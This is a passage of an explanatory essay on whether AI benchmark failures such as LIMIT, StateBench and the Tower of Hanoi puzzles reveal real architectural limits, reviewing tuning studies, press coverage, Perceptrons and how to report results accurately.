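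The real data also showed that older artificial tests of recall were too easy. Convolution models passed those tests, which had one query per sequence and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens, but failed at recall in real text. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a harder test called multi-query associative recall (MQAR), with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. A sequence might pair A with 4, B with 3 and C with 6, and the model must then give the partners of several letters. Two-layer convolution models scored above 90% only when their width, the length of their internal vectors, was at least the length of the sequence. Transformers with a width of just 64 scored perfectly at every length tested, up to 512.

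### The learning rate

The MQAR experiments seemed to support a proven limit, since Arora and colleagues had also analyzed how large convolution models must be to solve the task. But for each model they tried only four values of the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, repeated the tests with many more learning rates, in a study of over 3,000 training runs. Transformers succeeded across a wide range. Hyena and Mamba, a state-space model, scored near zero at most learning rates and nearly perfectly in a narrow window, which the original four values could miss. With a suitable rate, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width. (The original paper hadn't tested Mamba, but a run of its code with the original learning rates made Mamba look far weaker.)

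A model's depth and width also mattered. On a string-copying task, a Mamba model with 80 million parameters scored 0%. Doubling the number of layers increased its size to 150 million parameters and its score to 16%. Widening the model to the same size instead raised the score to 100%. A researcher who matched models only by number of parameters could easily have reported the 16% as a limit of the architecture.

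Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the two families differ mainly in how well they train rather than in what they can express. Their results for Mamba support this, but their results for Hyena are more mixed. Even with careful tuning, Hyena lagged behind transformers at small widths, and with one layer it needed a width greater than the sequence length.

These findings weaken the inference that a proven limit causes the performance gap on ordinary text, because better tuning might close part of that gap without any attention layers. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained only on artificial tasks, so it isn't known how much of the gap tuning would close. The findings don't change how often recall occurs in ordinary text.

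### Sensitivity in short programs

There is less evidence that StateBench's hard levels occur in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* looked for such evidence in CruxEval, a test in which a model reads a Python function and an input and works out the output. The paper traced each program's execution on its given input, with loops written out as separate steps. It then measured sensitivity as it had for StateBench, by counting the steps where a changed value could affect the output.

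For example, suppose a program sets x to 5, sets x to 8, adds 1 to x and returns x. Changing x just after the second or third step changes the result, but changing it just after the first doesn't, because the second step overwrites it. The sensitivity is therefore two out of three.

CruxEval programs clustered at very low and very high sensitivity, with others spread in between. High sensitivity is typical of StateBench's two harder levels, so Petty and colleagues suggest that natural code requires the harder kinds of state tracking.

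StateBench relies on a theorem about how sensitivity grows as sequences of one kind get longer, but the theorem doesn't classify a single short program. In StateBench's data, sensitivity ranges from 0 to 0.91 at the overwrite level and from 0.04 to 1 at the swap level, so a program with a sensitivity of 0.8 could belong to either. A program that adds one letter to a string at each step would also have very high sensitivity, since every letter appears in the output. But a model could write that output by copying the letters in order, without tracking any swaps.

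CruxEval also may not represent natural code well. Its 800 functions are only 3 to 13 lines long, and Gu and colleagues had a language model write them for the 2024 benchmark. Programs this short can't show how often real software needs the long sequences on which models fail in StateBench.

The analysis doesn't address the fourth claim, because it doesn't compare models' accuracy on programs with high and low sensitivity. Gu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 predicted 81% of CruxEval outputs when it could reason step by step, so high sensitivity can't be much of an obstacle in programs of this length. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that the role of such patterns in natural data is an open question. A useful next step would be to take longer programs from public repositories, sort their updates by StateBench level, and compare models' accuracy between levels on programs of equal length.

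### Words that a model can never choose

Some proven limits matter very little in practice. A language model chooses its next token by computing the dot product of an internal vector with each token's vector and taking the token with the highest score. If a token's vector lies inside the shape spanned by the others, its score is always a weighted average of theirs. At least one other token then scores as high or higher, so the model can never choose that token.

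For example, if three tokens' vectors are at the corners of a triangle and a fourth token's vector is at its center, the fourth token's score is always the average of the other three, so the model can never rank it alone in first place. This might seem common when a model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens but vectors with only hundreds of dimensions. David Demeter and colleagues found examples in small language models in 2020.

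In 2022, Andreas Grivas, Nikolay Bogoychev and Adam Lopez checked 150 public language and translation models for unreachable tokens, meaning tokens that no internal vector would rank first. An algorithm can determine this for each token from the model's weights, without waiting for the model to make an error. They found unreachable tokens in 13 of the models, but the tokens were very rare and the researchers thought they were unlikely to affect quality.

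The answer can change when a model has to output combinations. In 2024 Grivas, Vergari and Lopez studied models that assign several labels to a text at once, and showed that a similar bottleneck can make exponentially many combinations of labels unreachable. They demonstrated such combinations on three widely used datasets. Their case is closer to LIMIT, where the difficulty also comes from combinations. But an unreachable combination does harm only if it is the correct one for some text, so the number of unreachable combinations doesn't measure the harm.

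### Graphs that look the same

Graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, also have a well-known limit. In the standard kind, each node repeatedly collects information from its neighbors. These networks can't distinguish two graphs if a simple procedure called the 1-WL test can't. The test gives every node the same color, then repeatedly recolors each node based on its own color and its neighbors' colors.

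The test can't tell a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbors, so all the nodes always have the same color. The test also can't tell apart the carbon skeletons of some real molecules, such as decalin, which has two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl, which has two five-carbon rings joined by a bond.

BREC, a 2023 benchmark by Yanbo Wang and Muhan Zhang, consists of 400 pairs of different graphs that neither the 1-WL test nor a standard graph network can separate. It is therefore good for comparing more powerful designs, but it doesn't measure how often such graphs occur.

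In 2022, Markus Zopf found that the 1-WL test could identify almost all graphs in most standard datasets. He also calculated the highest accuracy that the limit allows. A model that cannot tell several graphs apart is most accurate when it gives them all their most common label. This maximum was often close to 100%, so the limit could explain only a small part of the models' errors.

The calculation is a good example for other benchmarks to follow because it uses a theorem to work out the most performance that a proven limit could take away on real data. But the result depends on the datasets. A chemist who must distinguish molecules like decalin and bicyclopentyl could need a more powerful network even if such pairs are rare in general.

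### Failures labeled by hand

The highest estimate of real harm from limited embeddings comes from product search. In *The Voronoi Bottleneck*, Balne, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) analyzed 500 failed searches by a single-vector system at Walmart's technology division. They attributed 40.2% of the failures to capacity, meaning that the vectors had too few dimensions to represent the pattern of relevant products. They attributed 35.2% to near misses that a second ranking stage could fix, and 24.6% to poor representations that better training data could fix.

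The main text describes the labeling only as "manual analysis" and gives no rule for telling the three types apart. This matters because a person can't tell that a model has too few dimensions by reading a query and a list of wrong products. A product may be missing because no query vector could rank it first, or because the model chose the wrong query vector, and both failures look the same. To tell them apart, someone has to search for a better query vector.

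The paper's other figures make the capacity explanation unlikely. Balne and colleagues estimate that their data needs at least about 50 dimensions, but their vectors have 768. They reply that training can't use all the available dimensions. That may be true, but then the problem is learnability rather than capacity.

Even the figure of 50 is doubtful. It comes from the formula δ log n / log δ, where δ is the average number of queries for which a product is relevant and n is 100,000. With δ at 1.43, the formula gives 46. If δ falls to 1.1, it gives 133, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 1. A sensible measure of difficulty wouldn't rise when there are fewer relevant pairs to represent.

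The proposed remedy, a new training method, is further evidence against the labels. It raised recall@100 from 83.0% to 84.9% without adding dimensions. Training can't increase the capacity of vectors with a fixed number of dimensions, so any failure it fixed wasn't a true capacity failure.

The 40.2% also doesn't measure how often customers meet the problem, because a language model wrote the queries and the data was built to contain the problem. Balne and colleagues argue that artificial data makes the test harder for their theory, since the theory would be refuted if the method failed on data built to put pressure on capacity. They list real customer queries as future work.

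### Estimating how common a failure is in your own data

The studies above suggest a procedure for checking whether failure on a benchmark matters for a particular system. The example below uses invented figures for a company that wants to know how often its customers ask for two unrelated kinds of document at once.

1. **Write the rule first.** Define the pattern so that a program can find it, as Arora and colleagues did with repeated token pairs. The rule should depend on the query and the documents, not on whether the search failed.

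2. **Sample real use at random.** Take 1,000 searches from the logs, including successful ones, and count a query as often as people made it. If none of the 1,000 fits the rule, the true share of fitting queries is probably below 0.3%.

3. **Check the rule by hand.** Two people should judge a sample separately, without knowing which searches failed. Suppose the rule flags 80 searches and they agree with 60. They also check 200 of the 920 unflagged searches and find four that the rule missed, which suggests about 18 missed searches in all. The corrected total is 78, or 7.8%.

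4. **Compare failure rates.** Match searches that have the pattern with ordinary ones of similar length and with a similar number of correct answers. Suppose 30% of the first group fail and 12% of the second. The pattern then adds 18 percentage points to the failure rate in 7.8% of searches, which is about 1.4 failures per 100 searches, or roughly a tenth of all failures. Counting every failed search that has the pattern would give more than a sixth, because some of those searches would have failed anyway.

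5. **Try a targeted fix and a control.** The company could search with several query vectors, and compare the result with a larger single-vector model that costs about the same to run. If the first fix helps mainly on searches with the pattern, the pattern is probably a cause. To blame the number of dimensions, the company would also have to show that no query vector could have found the right documents.

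6. **Repeat the count for search agents.** Weller and colleagues expect agents and detailed instructions to make unusual combinations more common. A company that records whether a person or an agent wrote each query can test that forecast by comparing the two shares every few months.

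## What a failure or a pass shows

Promptriever's recall@2 of 3.0% on the full version of LIMIT is a result for one model on one test. Within weeks of the paper's release, news sites were reporting scores like this as a limit on AI search in general. Claims usually widen like this in steps, and each step needs evidence beyond the score.

### From one score to a claim about AI

| Claim | Extra evidence it needs |
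|---|---|
| This model fails this test | A correct answer key, a suitable prompt and enough questions |
| Models trained this way fail | Several such models with well-tuned settings, and a different way of training that works |
| This architecture cannot succeed | A proof that covers the finished test at its actual size |
| Any system containing such a model fails | A demonstration that no other part of the system can supply the answer |
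| AI cannot do this | An argument that covers every method, including ones nobody has tried |

A model that gets none of 30 problems right could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%.

The hardest inference is from failed training to a limit of the architecture. Failed training runs, however many, don't prove that an architecture is incapable of a task, because a single success would refute that claim. Without a proof, a researcher can say only that nobody has yet found a way to train the architecture for the task.

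The last claim is false for both LIMIT and StateBench, since a short conventional program solves either one.

### LIMIT in the press

Much of the coverage concerned retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *Deepmind finds RAG limit with fixed-size embeddings* (Gülen, 2025) reported that embeddings with 512 dimensions reach their limit at around 500,000 documents, and embeddings with 4,096 dimensions at 250 million. A company could easily conclude that its search engine will stop working when its database passes 500,000 documents.

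But those figures are extrapolations from the free-embedding experiment, and they concern retrieving *every pair* of documents, not searching a database in general.

Fine-tuning barely helped in Weller and colleagues' experiment, but they fine-tuned only one model with one kind of training data, and others later got better results with different data. VentureBeat relied on the experiment to claim that the models "fundamentally lack the capacity to solve the task", and TechTalks' *New DeepMind research reveals a fundamental limit in vector embeddings* presents it as proof that the difficulty is intrinsic to the architecture. The VentureBeat article also quotes the researchers as saying that "the geometric capacity is there" and that nobody has yet trained models to use all of it, which fits the later results much better.

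The researchers caused some of the confusion by telling VentureBeat that a system which keeps returning only one of several required documents is clearly hitting the geometric limits. But a model that encodes the query badly fails in the same way.

*Retrieval Faces Hard Limits* judged the importance of the result better, calling the limit "real, but not alarming" because users usually ask for related information. But it gave the wrong cause, that some pairs of documents inevitably lie too far apart for any query to be closest to both. This isn't true of LIMIT's 46 relevant documents in vectors of the lengths tested.

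The abstract by Weller and colleagues also uses the phrase "fundamental limitation", so it didn't originate with journalists. The limitations section of the ICLR version is much more modest. It says that the theory doesn't necessarily apply to other architectures, such as multi-vector models, and can't be used to predict which combinations of documents a model will miss. It also leaves open how many dimensions a system needs if some mistakes are allowed. This last point matters most for interpreting the scores, because a proof that a model can't reach 100% gives no reason to expect a score as low as 3%.

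### What *Perceptrons* proved

The best-known case of a widened limit is the reception of Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A perceptron that sees each input separately cannot compute exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert studied a more powerful machine, but people often summarize their book as a proof that neural networks cannot compute exclusive-or.

Their perceptron has a first layer of fixed units, each of which can compute any function of the input points it receives. A single trained unit then adds up the weighted outputs and compares the total with a threshold. One first-layer unit that receives both inputs is enough to compute exclusive-or. The book's main results concern the perceptron's *order*, the largest number of points that any one first-layer unit receives.

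A perceptron needs order n to compute parity on n points, meaning that at least one of its units has to look at every point. Suppose a perceptron of order k works. Reordering the points doesn't change how many are on, so averaging the weights over all reorderings gives another perceptron that works. Its weighted sum depends only on m, the number of points that are on, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. (If the units check whether two points are both on, for example, the sum is proportional to m(m − 1)/2.) As m rises from 0 to n, the sum has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do that at most k times, so k must be at least n.

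The proof doesn't cover networks with several trained layers. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units could compute any logical function, but in 1969 nobody had a good general method for training them. Minsky and Papert had only an "intuitive judgment that the extension" to several layers "is sterile", and they called for research to confirm or reject it.

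Many readers remembered the judgment as part of the proof. In 1996 the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who had interviewed many of the people involved, described how an "official history" formed in which the book showed that neural networks were hopeless and researchers therefore abandoned them. By his account, researchers already knew that single-layer machines were limited. The simple story later suited both sides because it justified the dominance of rival approaches to AI and let the researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s present their work as overcoming a famous obstacle.

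It is still uncertain how much damage *Perceptrons* did. In the 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert argued that progress had nearly stopped before 1969 for lack of good theory. Papert also admitted that some hostility toward the perceptron researchers had driven the work. When Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks with hidden units in 1985, they undermined Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgment but did not disprove any of the book's theorems.

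### A puzzle test without a theorem

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a similar claim, without a proof, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

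The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. Around the same point they began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their 64,000-token limit left. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning, but suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". An entrepreneur quoted in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* went further, declaring that Apple had proved that these models "don't actually reason at all".

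The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely by Claude Opus. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Even so, some of its objections are serious.

One objection concerns output length. At about ten tokens per move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks takes more than 300,000 tokens, so no model could have written it within the limit. But a solution for 12 disks fits, and the models were already failing at about eight, where a solution takes roughly 2,600 tokens. The first version of Lawsen's reply put the cutoff at six or seven disks because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. After correcting this, Lawsen argued that models choose to stop early to avoid long answers.

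Saving space doesn't explain most of the errors, because a model that was only saving space would cut its answer short rather than make a wrong move. Shojaee and colleagues replied that in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes about 1,000 moves, the first illegal or wrong move typically came at around move 100. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the paper.

The models must have made more errors per move on larger puzzles, because slips at a constant rate would not have added up to such poor results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. If that means it solved 95% of attempts, the same error rate per move would predict about 66% success on eight disks, which take 255 moves. Its actual success rate was near zero. Random sampling of tokens wasn't the main cause of the failures, because DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse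 on the Tower of Hanoi without it.

Two follow-up studies also found failures on the Tower of Hanoi that output length can't explain. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. In ten trials per puzzle size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave a model an interface that kept track of the disks, but this did not delay the collapse in its performance.

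The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study included such cases and marked the models wrong. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these cases and pointed out that their models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

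Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. This doesn't completely reverse the earlier result, because the large cases use a boat for four, which makes the puzzle much easier. One pair can take another across, return, and fetch the next. Everyone stays with their own partner, so nobody breaks the rule, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works.

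Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, but admitted that he ran too few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data and that using a tool isn't the same as reasoning. The two results are compatible, because the models could write down the procedure without being able to carry it out reliably step by step.

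The evidence therefore supports the claim that several reasoning models of 2025 failed on long, exact sequences of moves. Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, saw the study as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose language models' failings. The evidence can't show that the architecture itself caused the failures, and later results on a related task count against that explanation. In Lee's small test in late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly followed 1,000 room swaps by reasoning in text.

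### When a model's limit carries over to a system

Lawrence Chan of the AI evaluation organization METR raised a different objection, quoted in The Decoder. He argued that even if a language model can't reason in the way Apple's researchers meant, a model with a code interpreter can, and most people use models with such tools. He asked why anyone should judge a model without them.

A model that fails a benchmark may still work as part of a larger system if the other components can make up for what it lacks. They can't if every answer has to pass through the model and it has already lost the necessary information. Search systems often use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the first model's results. On the full version of LIMIT, Promptriever's first 100 results contain 18.9% of the correct documents, so even a perfect reranker given only those results can't find more than that.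 If BM25 supplies the first 100 results instead, the maximum is 93.6%.

Step-by-step reasoning is another way to remove a limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can solve every finite state-tracking problem, including S₅, if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input's length. (The proof uses a slightly generalized form of the usual normalization.) For S₅, the model can write the current arrangement after each update, so the next step only has to combine that arrangement with one more update, using a fixed table of 120 × 120 entries.

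The TC⁰ limit still applies to a model that takes a logarithmic number of steps. With V possible tokens and c log₂ n steps, the model could write only n^(c log₂ V) different texts. This number is polynomial in n, so a fixed-depth circuit could check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would produce.

*Lost in Transmission*, a 2025 paper by Tobias Schnabel and colleagues at Microsoft, proposes another explanation for why intermediate steps help. It treats a language model as having limited internal communication. Wherever the input is split in two, the model can pass a summary of a few bits from the first part to the second, and can look up a few tokens from the first part while processing the second. A problem counts as easy if a constant amount of communication is enough for every split and input length, and as hard if the required amount grows with input length.

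For example, checking whether any of 200 reviews is negative takes one bit, which records whether a negative one has appeared so far. Checking whether most are positive takes a count, which has 101 possible values after 100 reviews. The summary therefore needs seven bits at that point, and the number of bits grows with the input. Checking whether two points in a network are connected requires much more.

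In the experiments, versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini generally succeeded on the easy problems and failed on fairly small instances of the hard ones. Schnabel and colleagues also proved that with a chain of thought, a constant amount of communication is enough for any problem a computer can solve. For example, a model counting reviews can write down the running total, so each step becomes easy.

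This account is a hypothesis about how trained models behave, not a limit that follows from their architecture. It predicts which tasks will be hard better than it explains why. An idealized transformer can find a majority in one pass by averaging over all the reviews, and seven bits is very little for a network that passes on thousands of numbers. If the account is right, training must leave models able to pass on far less usable information than their size suggests.

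### The cost of working around a limit

Even when a workaround exists, it may take too much computation to be practical. In Lee's test, Opus used about 25 reasoning tokens per room swap. At that rate, StateBench's longest sequences, with 64,000 assignments, would take 1.6 million tokens each. Searching LIMIT with a cross-encoder alone would mean running the model 50 million times, once for each combination of 1,000 queries and 50,000 documents. An embedding model would run only 51,000 times, once for each query and each document.

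A model may also fail to use a workaround that it has. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that some setting of the weights makes a transformer write useful steps, but not that training will find that setting. The models Apple tested cut their reasoning short when the puzzles got harder. GPT-6 Sol and Luna failed most of the harder StateBench problems until Lee gave them a code tool. Such a model may therefore fail again for a customer who calls it without the tool or turns reasoning off to save money.

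A benchmark should report separate results for the model alone and for the model with its usual tools, along with the time and cost of each. The model-only result helps researchers understand the model, but a buyer usually needs to know how it performs with tools.

### Why overstated failures mislead

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman argues that exaggerating failures misleads people as much as exaggerating success does. Researchers who exaggerate failures often see themselves as correcting hype.

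One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test. The average score of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Researchers kept citing the result as evidence about language technology in general after much better models had replaced the ones tested. Bowman also warns about test questions that researchers select because a model gets them wrong. A low score on such questions doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

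Bowman gives two reasons to avoid false claims about what AI can't do. Researchers who make them lose credibility, which they need when they warn about real harms such as biased screening of job applications. And if the public and policymakers believe the technology is weaker than it is, they will prepare too late for its effects. The second reason looks stronger now than in 2022, since many forecasters have admitted that they underestimated AI progress.

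Companies have far more money for publicity than their critics, but exaggerating failures rarely corrects for exaggerated successes. A hospital that hears both that a model can do everything and that it can't reason at all still doesn't know whether the model can check a prescription. Bowman asks researchers to say which systems failed and under what conditions, not to hide failures.

### Competence and performance

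Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance is useful for cases like the Tower of Hanoi. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is the use of that knowledge in real situations. Similarly, someone who knows how to multiply may still get the product of two ten-digit numbers wrong without paper, because they run out of working memory. The wrong answer is evidence about their performance, and letting them use paper is a better test of their competence.

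The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines often ignore this distinction. Andrew Lampinen later gave an example. Earlier researchers had found that language models did worse than people on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had.

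A representational limit is a limit on competence. Most failures on LIMIT look different, because the vectors can easily hold its answer key but trained encoders don't produce vectors that encode it. Calling this competence is generous, since the architecture can represent the answers but no trained single-vector model has yet shown that ability on new queries.

Critics object that the distinction can excuse any failure, because a defender can always blame the prompt, the format or the output limit. Evaluators can test such an excuse by naming the obstacle in advance, removing it, and checking whether the model then succeeds. Lawsen's claim about output length was testable in this way, and it mostly failed when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked models for a few moves at a time.

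It is also unclear where a model's competence ends. When a person multiplies on paper, the paper is plainly separate from the person, but developers train language models to work partly through written reasoning. Researchers can reasonably differ on whether that reasoning counts as part of the model's competence, as long as they state their choice. For anyone who depends on the answer, performance is what matters. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose, it doesn't help the nurse that the model could have calculated the right one with a better prompt.

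### Real limits behind working products

The opposite error is to dismiss a proven limit because today's products work well. Neural networks learned exclusive-or decades ago, but a spam filter that just adds up one weight per word still can't learn a rule like "block messages that contain exactly one of these two words". Minsky and Papert's mathematics applies to this filter just as it did to the machines of the 1960s.

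A product may also work well because nobody has yet asked it for something it can't do. Under the margin bound of Weller and colleagues, a search engine needs vectors with at least 425 dimensions to return every possible set of 100 documents from a million with a margin γ of 0.1, so one with 256-dimensional vectors can't do it. Most customers will never notice, because they ask for related documents.

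Workarounds can also hide a weakness. A chatbot's success at following hundreds of swaps doesn't show that a smaller model can follow even a few without visible reasoning. In Lee's test, Qwen3.8-27B usually failed to combine just two rearrangements without it.

### What a pass shows

A high score on a limit-targeting benchmark has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Example | How to check |
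|---|---|---|
| The system used a shortcut | A program matches LIMIT's items as strings | Add decoys or synonyms that block the shortcut |
| The system trained on the test | Qwen3-Embedding-4B gets 100% on LIMIT queries it trained on and 6.8% on new ones | Generate new questions and answers |
| The system used a method that the theorem doesn't cover | GPT-6 Sol solves StateBench problems with code | Turn the method off and see whether the failure returns |
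| One of the theorem's assumptions is false for the system | Gated DeltaNet tracks self-updates, possibly with the help of rounding | Compare the real system with the idealized one |

If a benchmark is generated by a program, its author can easily check whether a model was trained on the test by running the generator again with a new random seed. The new problems should have the same length and difficulty as the old ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 95% to 85%, the author needs about 140 problems in each set. If developers trained the model on the generator itself, new problems from it won't reveal this, so the author should also change the vocabulary and the format.

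It isn't always clear what counts as a shortcut. The ferry routine that solves River Crossing with a boat for four is a valid solution, but a researcher testing difficult planning would have to exclude it because it makes the planning unnecessary. Benchmark authors should therefore decide before testing which methods count as success. A search company, for example, may accept exact word matching for product codes but not for customers' descriptions of what they want.

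When a system combines several methods, the most informative check is to turn some of them off. Suppose a model solves 90% of long swap problems with reasoning and code, 85% with code alone and 5% with neither. Code is enough for most of the success, and the one-pass theorem may still describe the model with both turned off. If the score stays at 90% with everything turned off, the author should look for leaked answers or a hidden tool, and then check whether the theorem covers sequences of that length. When a theorem covers both the system and the test, a perfect score is impossible, so getting one would show that the author had misunderstood something.

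### Rewriting a headline

Gülen's headline, *Deepmind finds RAG limit with fixed-size embeddings*, suggests that every RAG system will fail at some database size. A more accurate headline would be "Search models miss most matches in an artificial test", with an opening paragraph like this:

One test used six single-vector embedding models to search 50,000 artificial lists of people's likes for everyone who likes a particular thing. None of the models had been trained for the task, and their first 100 results included 3% to 19% of the correct documents. A keyword search found 94%. The models' vectors are long enough to store the answers, so the likely causes of the low scores include unfamiliar documents, the size of the collection and poor handling of new queries. The test doesn't show how often search fails in ordinary use.

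This version gives the type of model, the conditions, the probable causes and the scope. A reader who runs a search engine could act on it, for example by adding keyword search and testing the result on real queries.

Anyone reporting a result from a limit-targeting benchmark can use the same checks:

- Name the models, their versions and the date of the test.
- Give the input size, the number of questions, the output limit, and whether the models could reason in text or use tools.
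- Confirm that every question has a correct answer and that some other system or person can find it.
- State what the theorem assumes, and whether it rules out a high score at the size tested.
- Call the cause unknown unless an experiment has separated it from the alternatives.
- Give the score of the complete system next to the model's own score, with the cost of each.
- For a high score, report results on new questions and on a version that blocks the obvious shortcut.
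- Say how common the task is in real use, or that nobody has measured it.
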